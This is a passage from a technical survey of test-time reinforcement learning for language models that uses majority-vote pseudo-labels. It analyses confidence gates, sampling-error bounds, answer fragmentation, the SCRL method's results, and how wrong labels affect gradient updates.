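Other studies disagree about which tokens are most informative. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy in the last part of the response correlated much better with accuracy than entropy in the first part, but that the entropy of the final answer tokens alone correlated poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that the answer tokens gave the best separation within a question for four of their five models. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores a response by its least confident stretches and reports AUROCs on MATH of 0.83 to 0.87 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.71 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-3B. Those are the best figures here, but some of the separation probably comes from differences between questions.

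On ten questions where the method in *CoRE* overturned a wrong majority, confidence in the correct answer was on average 0.78 nats per token higher than in the wrong one. Confidence helped to select those questions, so the average is bound to look favourable. On most of them, the wrong majority consisted of empty or endlessly repeating outputs, which are easy to recognise. On a geometry question with a fluent wrong answer, the gap was 0.05 nats per token.

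Vote counts also predict correctness in some cases and not in others. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) found that on 64 problems from MATH-500, the majority answer was right more often when its observed margin was larger. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that the majority answer of Qwen2.5-7B was right on 52.5 percent of the questions with the highest agreement, compared with 36.9 percent overall. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 28.6 and 31.3 percent, so high agreement was not a useful sign of correctness for that model. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so wrong votes can't spread as widely as they do on open-ended problems.

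*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement with two ways of asking the model how confident it is, using gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the model's own confidence rating from 0 to 100, and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. With only 50 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. On AIME, all three measures correlated only weakly with correctness.

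### Sampling error

The vote is a sample, so a gate sees estimates of the model's true answer rates. Suppose the correct answer has probability $p^*$ and leads every rival by at least $D > 0$, with $K$ possible answers in total. Vakada and colleagues prove that a vote of $G$ independent rollouts fails to pick the correct answer with probability at most

$$(K-1)\,e^{-G D^2/2}$$

The proof handles one rival answer $a$ at a time. Let $Z_g$ be +1 if rollout $g$ gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives $a$, and 0 otherwise. Each $Z_g$ has mean $\mu = p^* - p_a \ge D$. The sum of the $Z_g$ is the correct answer's vote lead over $a$, so $a$ ties or wins only if the sum is 0 or less.

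For any $\lambda > 0$, the quantity $e^{-\lambda \sum Z_g}$ is at least 1 exactly when the sum is 0 or less, and the probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is at most its average. The rollouts are independent, so that average is a product of $G$ equal factors. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits each factor for a variable that lies between −1 and 1:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_g Z_g \le 0\Big] \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\lambda Z}\big)^G \;\le\; e^{G(-\lambda\mu + \lambda^2/2)}$$

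The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \mu$, where it equals $e^{-G\mu^2/2}$, which is at most $e^{-GD^2/2}$. The vote can fail only if at least one of the $K-1$ rivals ties or wins, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each rival's probability of tying or winning.

| True margin $D$ | Bound per rival with 64 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.88 | 1,534 |
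| 0.125 | 0.61 | 384 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 24 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of rollouts needed. With 64 rollouts, a true margin of 0.5 is practically safe, while at 0.125 the bound guarantees very little. On a question with four options, the factor of $K-1 = 3$ raises the bound at 0.125 above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound is pessimistic, though. If the true rates of the top two answers are 28 in 64 and 20 in 64, a margin of 0.125, the runner-up ties or wins about 14 percent of the time, while the bound gives 61 percent. The factor $K-1$ also loosens the bound on open-ended problems by counting every scattered answer, although most have no realistic chance of winning. The proof does not assume that the leading answer is correct, so when the most likely answer is wrong, more rollouts only make the wrong label more stable.

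A gate can't use $D$ directly because it only sees the observed margin. The standard error of that margin follows from the same variable. $Z^2$ equals 1 when a rollout gives either of the top two answers, so the variance of $Z$ is $p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2$, and

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{G}}$$

The standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{(0.9375 - 0.1914)/64} \approx 0.11$ for Q3 and the same for Q4, from $\sqrt{(0.75 - 0.0039)/64}$. Q3's lead of 0.44 is about four standard errors, while Q4's lead of 0.06 is just over half of one. Q2 has a standard error of 0.08, and its lead is almost two standard errors. A fresh sample from the same rates would put Q2's runner-up ahead about one time in forty. The vote share is less noisy than the margin, with a standard error of 0.06 for Q4.

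Yan and colleagues' margin threshold of 0.125 is therefore only slightly more than one standard error on a question like Q4. If the model gives each of two answers 37.5 percent of the time, one of them will still lead by more than 0.125 in about one in five votes of 64 rollouts, and the gate will accept that answer. Yan and colleagues kept the same thresholds when they used 32 rollouts, and there such a question would pass more than one time in three.

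### Equivalent answers that count as different

A program that counts votes can easily count the same answer as several different ones. Suppose the correct answer to Q1 is one third and its 48 correct rollouts write it in three ways: 22 as 1/3, 16 as 0.333 and 10 as 0.33. If the program compares answers as strings, the vote share falls from 0.75 to 0.34, the margin falls from 0.63 to 0.09, and the answer entropy rises from 1.00 to 1.78, about the same as Q4's. The question then fails both of Yan and colleagues' conditions, even though the model's confidence in the answer has not changed.

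Fragmentation can also change the label. If the 26 correct votes in Q4 split into 14 and 12, the wrong answer wins with 22. Splitting the runner-up's votes instead raises the measured confidence. If Q4's 22 wrong votes split into two groups of 11, the margin rises from 0.06 to 0.23 and the question passes the gate, even though the wrong answer still has 22 votes in total.

Yan and colleagues attribute part of their method's worst result to fragmentation. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5 percent accuracy with their gated method and 33.5 percent with plain majority voting, using the same 64 rollouts. They point out that answers to physics problems vary in numerical precision and form, so the correct solution is spread over several near-identical answers. They also think the small model lacks the necessary physics knowledge. The gate abstained too often in either case, and they did not measure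 how much each cause contributed.

Comparing answers by symbolic equivalence, as Mehrish and Vascon do, helps because it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. It can't merge 1/3 with 0.33, because the two numbers are different, so rounded answers need a numerical tolerance. But a tolerance can also merge answers that should stay separate. With a tolerance of 5 percent, 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, but 1.00 doesn't match 1.08, so the groups may depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

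Rollouts with no usable answer also need a rule. In one case that Mehrish and Vascon describe, the most common answer to a simple algebra problem was an empty answer box, with 5 of 64 votes, while the correct answer had 2. Bahuguna drops such rollouts before counting, which prevents an empty answer from winning the vote but changes the denominator of the vote share. If 20 of 64 rollouts have no answer, 26 votes are a share of 0.41 of all rollouts and 0.59 of those with an answer, so the same threshold is much easier to pass when rollouts without an answer are dropped.

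## Reward coverage against reward noise

A gate that keeps out wrong pseudo-labels will usually keep out some correct ones too. Coverage, the fraction of training questions whose pseudo-reward passes the gate, measures how much is left. To see whether the remaining labels are any better, researchers look at label accuracy among the questions that pass. For $M$ questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q=1}^{M} g_q, \qquad \text{accuracy of passing labels} = \frac{\sum_q g_q\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a_q = a^*_q]}{\sum_q g_q}$$

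where $g_q$ is 1 if question $q$ passes and 0 otherwise, $\hat a_q$ is the majority answer and $a^*_q$ is the true answer. Anyone can compute coverage from the votes alone. The accuracy requires an answer key, so researchers can measure it on benchmarks, but nobody can measure it on questions that really have no answers.

### Declining to answer

Selective prediction, an older branch of machine learning, uses the same two numbers for classifiers that may decline to answer. For example, a program that reads X-rays might classify the ones it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. Raising its confidence threshold sends more X-rays to the doctor and should make the program more accurate on those it still classifies. Yan and colleagues borrow this vocabulary when they call their gate a selective labelling rule with abstention.

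The analogy with the X-ray program is useful but loose. The program's designers can use labelled X-rays to measure its accuracy at each threshold, while test-time reinforcement learning has no labels for this purpose. Declining an X-ray also leaves the program unchanged, whereas a gate determines what the model learns. A gate that passed only 1 percent of the questions would probably train the model badly, even if all their labels were correct. However, rejection is temporary, because the model answers the question again in the next round and the new vote may pass the gate.

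For a fixed set of votes, raising a threshold can only remove labels, so the number of correct labels never goes up. The proportion of correct labels improves only if the rejected labels are less accurate than those kept. In the four invented questions from earlier, plain voting has a coverage of 1 and a label accuracy of 0.5. Yan and colleagues' gate admits only Q1 (correct) and Q3 (wrong), which halves coverage and leaves accuracy at 0.5. Real votes are usually more informative than this, but they aren't guaranteed to be. As Wang and colleagues point out, a concentrated vote shows that resampling would give the same label, not that the label is correct.

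### A threshold sweep

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, measured both sides of this trade-off with a method that predates TTRL and doesn't use GRPO. Their main model, the base version of Llama-3 8B, answers each question 8 times, and a program picks one response with the most common answer ("chosen") and one with the least common answer ("rejected"). The model also writes 8 more responses at a higher temperature, because otherwise all the responses may agree and leave nothing to reject.

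Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Each pair has a weight $w$, the difference between the two answers' vote counts $V$ divided by the number of votes $k$:

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-)}\right) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+)$$

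Here $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model at the start of the round, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term is the DPO loss. The second directly raises the probability of the chosen response, divided by its length $|y^+|$. $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1.

The weight is the difference in vote share between the most common and least common answers, whereas a vote margin is the difference between the top two. If eight votes split 4, 3 and 1, the weight is 3/8 and the vote margin is 1/8. The weight can therefore be fairly high even when two answers are nearly tied.

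In addition to the weight, Prasad and colleagues apply a hard gate that keeps a question only if its most common answer has at least half of the votes. To choose this threshold, they varied it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured how much more often the chosen response was correct than the rejected one. The vote counts and the last column in the table are calculated from their figures.

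| Threshold (vote share) | Votes needed out of 8 | Accuracy gap, chosen minus rejected | Training pairs | Test accuracy (%) | Gap × pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 14.46 | – |
| 0.1 | 1 | 18% | 6,700 | 15.44 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 44% | 2,400 | 16.34 | 1,060 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% | 1,800 | 17.36 | 1,030 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 68% | 700 | 14.76 | 480 |

A threshold of 0.1 filters out nothing, because every top answer has at least one vote out of eight. Each increase in the threshold makes the pairs cleaner, and test accuracy rises up to a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the pairs are the cleanest in the sweep, but the trained model is barely better than the untrained one. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs are too few, and too alike, to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

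The last column helps to explain the pattern. A pair whose responses are both right or both wrong gives no information about correctness. Multiplying the gap by the number of pairs gives the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removed almost three quarters of the pairs but only about 15 percent of this net number, so most of what the gate discarded was noise. Raising it further to 0.7 cut the net number by more than half. A threshold of 0.5 therefore looks sensible for that model and dataset, although this measure ignores how varied the questions are.

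With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. The drop from 17.36 to 14.76 is too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 16.34 and 17.36 might be. Prasad and colleagues report one score per threshold, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The same 0.5 threshold let through far more of GSM8K than of MATH. About 5,300 of the 6,700 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, produced a usable pair in the first round. On MATH only about 600 of 6,700 did, and Prasad and colleagues made up for the shortage with 1,200 model-written problems. The vote also filtered these, since an unanswerable question is unlikely to produce a majority. Coverage is a much bigger concern for language models on hard problems than it was for FixMatch, whose strictest threshold still passed 92 percent of the images at the end of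 training.

After two rounds, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 63.9 percent on GSM8K and from 14.5 to 19.7 percent on MATH. A similar method that used the answer key reached 64.3 and 20.3 percent. Removing the weights but keeping the gate lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH in the first round, and by about 1 point on each in the second. In Prasad and colleagues' table, when the second-round MATH model answered by a vote of eight responses at test time, the unweighted version scored 25.6 percent and the weighted one 24.6. This is an exception to their statement that weighting was better in all cases.

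### The threshold depends on the possible answers

For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a complete grid of names and attributes, Prasad and colleagues lowered the first-round threshold to 2 votes out of 16. Two wrong grids are unlikely to match in every cell by chance, so two matching answers are good evidence that the grid is correct. The rank correlation between vote share and correctness (1 is perfect) was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, compared with 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. One round of training raised puzzle accuracy from 11.6 to 17.0 percent.

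Questions with two possible answers are at the other extreme. For these, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, used the simplest gate, a strict majority. Their 8-billion-parameter vision-language model labels each meme 16 times. If more than half of the rollouts agree on a label, those rollouts get the consensus reward, and otherwise none do. They applied this to 2,000 unlabelled memes per task, after ordinary training with labels.

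English memes have only two labels, "hateful" and "not hateful", so if all 16 rollouts give a usable label, only an 8–8 tie fails the gate. Coverage is therefore almost full even when the model is unsure. The share of hateful memes that the model recognised fell from 72.9 to 64.4 percent, while its accuracy on non-hateful ones rose, and macro-F1 (which weights each class equally) fell from 0.80 to 0.79. On Arabic memes, which have four labels, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612. These results come from a single random seed, and Kmainasi and colleagues point out that the unlabelled English memes came from different collections than the test set, so the gate may not have caused the difference.

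On open-ended mathematics problems, a strict majority is not guaranteed, and with 64 rollouts it requires at least 33 votes. A strict-majority gate admits the same questions as Yan and colleagues' gate among the four invented ones, but neither gate is always stricter. For example, a 33–31 split is a strict majority but fails the margin condition, while Yan and colleagues' gate admits a question with only 28 votes for the top answer if the other 36 are scattered. The second case is more typical of hard competition problems, so requiring a strict majority would exclude most of them.

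### Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning

Yan and colleagues' gate is part of Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), a method they presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Abstention leaves many questions without a positive label, and SCRL is designed to learn from these questions by identifying answers that are probably wrong.

An answer $a_j$ gets a negative label if its vote share $p_j$ is below 0.125 and the rollouts that gave it were, on average, at least as uncertain as the question's rollouts overall:

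$$p_j < 0.125 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar H_j \ge \bar H$$

Here $\bar H_j$ is the average token entropy of the rollouts that give answer $a_j$, and $\bar H$ is the average over all the question's rollouts. With 64 rollouts, an answer meets the first condition if it has at most 7 votes. The second condition is meant to protect a correct answer that the model gives rarely but fluently.

The reward for a rollout with answer $a_i$ is then

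$$R_i = p(a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = y^+] + \big(p(a_i) - 0.125\big)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{N}^-] - 0.1\,\big(\bar H(a_i) - \bar H\big)$$

where $y^+$ is now the positive label, if there is one, and $\mathcal{N}^-$ is the set of negative labels. The majority answer earns its vote share instead of a flat 1. A negative answer with one vote gets about −0.11 and one with seven votes about −0.02. The last term gives a small bonus to answers that the model wrote with low uncertainty. It is usually tiny, but GRPO's normalisation can enlarge it on questions where all the rewards are close to zero.

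Without the entropy term, the 48 correct rollouts in Q1 get 0.75 each, and the 8 rollouts with the most common wrong answer get 0 because their share of exactly 0.125 is not below the limit. In Q3, the 44 wrong rollouts get 0.69 each and the 16 correct ones get 0. In Q2 and Q4, rollouts with either of the two leading answers get 0, whether right or wrong, and only scattered answers with high uncertainty get a penalty.

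Penalising the scattered answers in Q2 and Q4 could eventually move these questions through the gate. Suppose training removed all the scattered answers and left the ratio between the two leading answers unchanged. In Q2, the wrong answer would pass with two thirds of the votes and a margin of one third. In Q4, the correct answer would have 54 percent of the votes and a margin of 0.08, which is still too small. This is an extreme case with invented numbers, but it shows that abstention with negative labels may only delay a wrong positive label.

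Yan and colleagues tracked the labels while training Qwen2.5-3B on AMC. Positive labels were more accurate than TTRL's, especially early on, and the proportion of questions with positive labels grew during training. Any sensible gate should produce this gain in accuracy, since the comparison is between the questions that pass and the full set. Negative labels were almost always right, which is unsurprising because a question has only one correct answer and most rare answers would be wrong under any rule.

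### Results and how far to trust them

The main comparison with TTRL uses two models and two rollout budgets. Each cell gives pass@1 in percent for TTRL and then for SCRL.

| Model and rollouts | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 32 | 2.6 → 8.4 | 39.4 → 41.5 | 66.9 → 68.2 | 31.6 → 29.5 | 25.0 → 25.7 | 33.1 → 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 3.9 → 7.7 | 39.5 → 41.3 | 72.8 → 73.4 | 33.5 → 29.5 | 23.5 → 24.5 | 34.6 → 35.3 |
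| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 | 16.8 → 26.9 | 65.7 → 66.9 | 85.7 → 85.6 | 14.5 → 41.6 | 25.5 → 25.4 | 41.6 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64 | 19.0 → 22.8 | 68.1 → 68.5 | 83.4 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 43.1 | 25.5 → 26.0 | 41.4 → 49.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's average gain of nearly 8 points comes mostly from Minerva, the set of physics-heavy problems. TTRL's training collapsed on Minerva, and the table shows its best scores before the collapse. Without Minerva, the average gain is 2.8 points with 32 rollouts and 1.9 with 64. The Minerva result is still important because SCRL rose from 10.1 percent to over 40 percent in both runs, while TTRL failed in both. TTRL also collapsed when used to train the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with 32 rollouts for the usual 10 passes, so Yan and colleagues used 4 passes for that comparison.

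The emphasis is on AIME 2025, where the votes are most dispersed, but this benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain, from 16.8 to 26.9, is about three problems. The gain from 2.6 to 8.4 is less than two problems, and those from 3.9 to 7.7 and from 19.0 to 22.8 are about one each. Evaluating 16 responses per problem makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't add problems or show how much the score would vary if training were repeated.

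Yan and colleagues report no repeated seeds and no error bars. Mehrish and Vascon, who trained with three seeds on the equally small AIME 2024, found standard deviations of up to 5.5 points, so a different seed could produce most of SCRL's individual gains on AIME 2025. SCRL did beat TTRL in all four comparisons on AIME 2025 and AMC, which makes a modest real benefit plausible, but its size is much less certain. On AIME 2025, the larger model scored lower after SCRL with 64 rollouts than with 32, although more votes should have given it better labels.

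The other comparisons are mixed. With SCRL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 21.9 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0 with TTRL. On AMC it scored 36.1 percent, compared with 32.3 with TTRL and 40.0 with a rival method that uses soft weights. Yan and colleagues copied these baseline scores from other papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gaps. With Qwen3-4B, which writes much longer reasoning, SCRL led TTRL on AIME 2025 by 2.7 points when responses were limited to about 10,000 tokens and by 0.9 points at about 15,000, and both leads amount to less than one problem.

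Filtering weak labels may also preserve variety in the model's answers. After training on AIME 2025 with TTRL or SCRL, Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same pass@1 on held-out AMC problems, at 27.3 percent with TTRL and 27.5 with SCRL. But pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct, fell from 67.5 percent before training to 54.2 with TTRL and 60.2 with SCRL. The TTRL model had lost more of the rare correct answers that later training might have reinforced.

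### Which parts of the method matter

Yan and colleagues removed one part of SCRL at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B with 32 rollouts.

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Full SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Without the gate on positive labels | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| Without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Without the entropy condition on negative labels | 3.6 | 39.3 |
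| With fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1 | 39.8 |

Removing the gate lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 4.5 points and raised AMC accuracy by 0.3. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak majorities do harm on hard problems, and that strict thresholds may hold back a model that is already fairly accurate. The direction makes sense, but the AIME difference is only about one and a third problems, and the AMC difference is about a quarter of a problem out of 83.

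The version without negative labels is the most informative about coverage because it is closest to a gate alone. It scored below plain TTRL on both benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it scored below the untrained model. So the gate helped only when combined with another source of feedback for the questions it rejected. The AIME scores are too low for firm conclusions, but the AMC result supports the same conclusion, since this version scored 1.7 points below TTRL and 3.8 below full SCRL.

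Yan and colleagues also varied the thresholds, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 rollouts:

| Minimum vote share | Minimum vote margin | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 19.0 | 66.6 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 18.8 | 66.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.0625 | 18.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 22.8 | 68.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 22.6 | 65.6 |

The paper interprets these results as support for strict thresholds on hard problems and looser ones on easier problems. On AMC, the best margin was 0.0625, and raising it to 0.25 lowered the score by 3.2 points, or fewer than three problems. The default setting's AMC score is 68.5 in one table and 67.5 in another, which suggests that a one-point difference means little.

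The AIME 2025 scores, including those from settings that changed the negative-label limit and the entropy weight, are all either between 18.5 and 19.2 or between 22.1 and 22.8. TTRL's 19.0 is in the lower group. The gap between the groups is about the value of one problem. After a long training run, a model tends to solve a given problem nearly always or nearly never, so the thresholds may have affected the AIME 2025 score only by changing whether the model learned one particular problem. The default settings had the highest AIME score in each sweep. If Yan and colleagues chose them for that reason, they indirectly used the answer key, and the comparison with TTRL is somewhat too favourable to SCRL.

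### Too much abstention

With the 3-billion-parameter model, SCRL scored lower than TTRL on Minerva at both rollout budgets, though both beat the untrained model's 21.4 percent. Yan and colleagues attribute SCRL's lower scores to excessive abstention, which they say resulted from the split votes and missing physics knowledge mentioned earlier. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not report coverage for Minerva.

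Doubling the rollouts raised TTRL's score from 31.6 to 33.5 and left SCRL's at 29.5. A share threshold would produce this pattern, because more rollouts make the estimate of a vote share more precise without making the share larger. If the modal answer has a true rate of 0.25, its observed share reaches 0.375 about 8 percent of the time with 32 rollouts and about 2 percent of the time with 64. When the leading answer is correct but has a low vote share, more rollouts therefore lower coverage under the threshold but make plain voting more likely to choose the right label.

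### Dropping rollouts instead of questions

Abstention applies to a whole question, but a filter can also remove individual rollouts. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 rollouts per question and grouped the answers by frequency. Common answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while answers of medium frequency varied widely in correctness. They consider this middle group the main source of wrong rewards.

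Their method therefore keeps every question and selects 32 of its 64 rollouts. Up to 16 come from the majority answer, and the rest come from the answers with the fewest votes. In Q4, this selects 16 correct rollouts as positives and the 16 scattered ones as negatives, and leaves out all 22 rollouts with the main wrong answer. In Q2, 16 wrong rollouts become positives, but the 10 correct ones are not penalized. Q3 has only 4 scattered rollouts, so the method also uses 12 of the 16 correct rollouts as negatives.

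Yu and colleagues tested this selection step without the rest of their method. Average accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 rose from 35.3 to 38.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rose from 45.9 to 46.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fell from 40.3 to 40.0 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. Only the Llama gain is large enough to take seriously, and it may not be due to cleaner labels, because the selection also caps positives at half of the group, which changes the advantages that GRPO computes.

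## Whether wrong majority labels do harm

Wrong pseudo-labels often do little damage to the model, although the case for a gate assumes that they harm it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared published runs that trained on majority votes with runs that used an answer key. In the six runs that did not train on the test questions, majority voting achieved 55 to 100 percent of the improvement from the key, averaging about 82 percent. In their own experiment, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the questions in the first training step. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points for the same model trained with the key.

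If wrong labels do so little harm, a gate may hurt training more by discarding questions than it helps by removing those labels. Yan and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this, since their gate without negative labels scored below plain majority voting.

### Lucky hits

Zuo and colleagues explain part of this with "lucky hits". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a wrong rollout that doesn't match it still correctly gets a reward of 0. Reward accuracy, the fraction of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the reward an answer key would give, can therefore be much higher than label accuracy.

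When the label is correct, every rollout gets the right reward. When it is wrong, the rollouts with the majority answer get 1 instead of 0, and the correct ones get 0 instead of 1. If the majority answer has vote share $p_1$ and the correct answer has share $p^*$, then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - p_1 - p^*$$

In Q2, 20 of the 64 rollouts give the wrong majority answer and 10 give the correct one, so the other 34 get the right reward. In Q3, only 4 of the 64 rollouts get the right reward.

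When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the initial label accuracy was 37 percent and the reward accuracy was 92 percent. These figures imply that about 87 percent of rollouts on the wrongly labelled questions still got the right reward. On those questions, the majority answer and the correct answer must together have had only about 13 percent of the votes, with the rest scattered among other answers.

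A reward accuracy of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model was right on AIME only 12.9 percent of the time. A program that gave every rollout a 0 would have been about 87 percent accurate and taught the model nothing. Positive rewards matter more than zeros because they are rare. Suppose 3 of 64 rollouts give the wrong majority answer, 1 is correct and 60 give scattered wrong answers. Reward accuracy is 94 percent, but GRPO gives each of the three rollouts with the majority answer an advantage of about +4.5 and every other rollout, including the correct one, about −0.2. Lucky hits explain why most of the zeros are right, but the useful positive rewards have to come from questions with correct labels.

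### The most misleading labels

The formula for reward accuracy implies that if a wrong answer passes a vote-share threshold of 0.375, at most 62.5 percent of the rollouts can get the right reward, and fewer if the correct answer also has votes. A threshold rejects wrong labels mainly on questions with scattered votes, where lucky hits are most common. The wrongly labelled questions that pass a gate therefore tend to have more misleading rewards than the ones it rejects.

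Near-ties are an exception. If 30 rollouts give the same wrong answer and 28 give the correct one, only the other 6 get the right reward. Yan and colleagues' margin condition rejects such a question.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure how misleading a label is by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the key and one from the pseudo-label. With GRPO's normalisation, this distance depends on the cosine between the lists, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are exact opposites. For a wrong label, the cosine works out as

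$$\cos = -\sqrt{\frac{p_1\,p^*}{(1-p_1)(1-p^*)}}$$

This is −0.29 for Q2 and −0.86 for Q3. Q2's label gives an update only weakly related to the correct one, while Q3's label gives an update nearly opposite to the correct one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the distance matters by using true labels for 20 percent of the questions and majority votes for the rest. They chose which questions got true labels either at random or by largest distance, which requires knowing the answers in advance. Over six mathematics benchmarks, choosing by distance raised average accuracy from 35.5 to 39.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 32.2 to 35.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model. It made no difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

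### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that labels should not be judged one question at a time. A training step combines many questions into a single update to shared parameters. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards would move the parameters. With 64 to 128 questions per update, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4 percent of the change in the model's output on that question for two Qwen3 models, and 0.83 percent for a small Llama model. Q3's wrong label would therefore have almost no effect on Q3 in a single step. It matters only if the errors on many questions move the parameters in the same direction.

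They split the majority-vote update into a part along the update from the answer key and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage. A positive $\beta$ shortens the step without changing its direction, much like a lower learning rate. The remainder $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which turns the update away from the right direction.

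Random errors mostly shrink the expected update. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward of $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so with 20 percent of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60 percent as long and points the same way.

For other errors, the result depends on how vectors add up. Take $B$ vectors with typical length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$, which is 0 if they have no common direction. The squared length of their sum consists of $B$ squared lengths and $B(B-1)$ cross terms, so it equals $B s^2(1 + (B-1)\rho)$. Without a common direction, the sum grows like $\sqrt{B}$, and with one it eventually grows like $B$. Applying this to the errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and to the key's gradients on all of them gives the relative size of the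 misdirection:

$$\frac{\|E_\perp\|^2}{\|G_{\text{key}}\|^2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

$s_e$ and $\rho_e$ describe the errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ describe the key's gradients. The table shows how far the update turns if half the labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the key's gradients, there is no shrinkage, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

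| Questions per update | Errors unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors aligned ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29° | 32° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 2,048 | 6° | 27° |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors even when half the labels are wrong, but they do little about errors with a common direction.

### What the gradients showed

Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies to majority voting by storing a compressed gradient for every rollout from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This let them compute the update that each reward would have produced from the same rollouts. Updates from different questions differ even when both use the answer key, so the cosine between two such updates is the ceiling for the comparison. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.606 between updates from two halves of a batch scored with the key, and 0.600 when one half was scored by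 majority vote instead. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they estimated that the cosine between the expected majority-vote and key updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models, which is 1 within the margin of error.

The errors on different questions were also barely aligned with each other, on average about the same as for a random reward, while the gradients from the answer key were clearly aligned. In the first batch, the majority-vote update still raised the expected accuracy on 82 percent of the 76 questions in the comparison that had wrong majorities, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

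In an experiment with artificial errors, the pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Flipping 20 percent of the answer key's rewards at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged. Flipping the same fraction by a common rule, targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect rollouts, reduced the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

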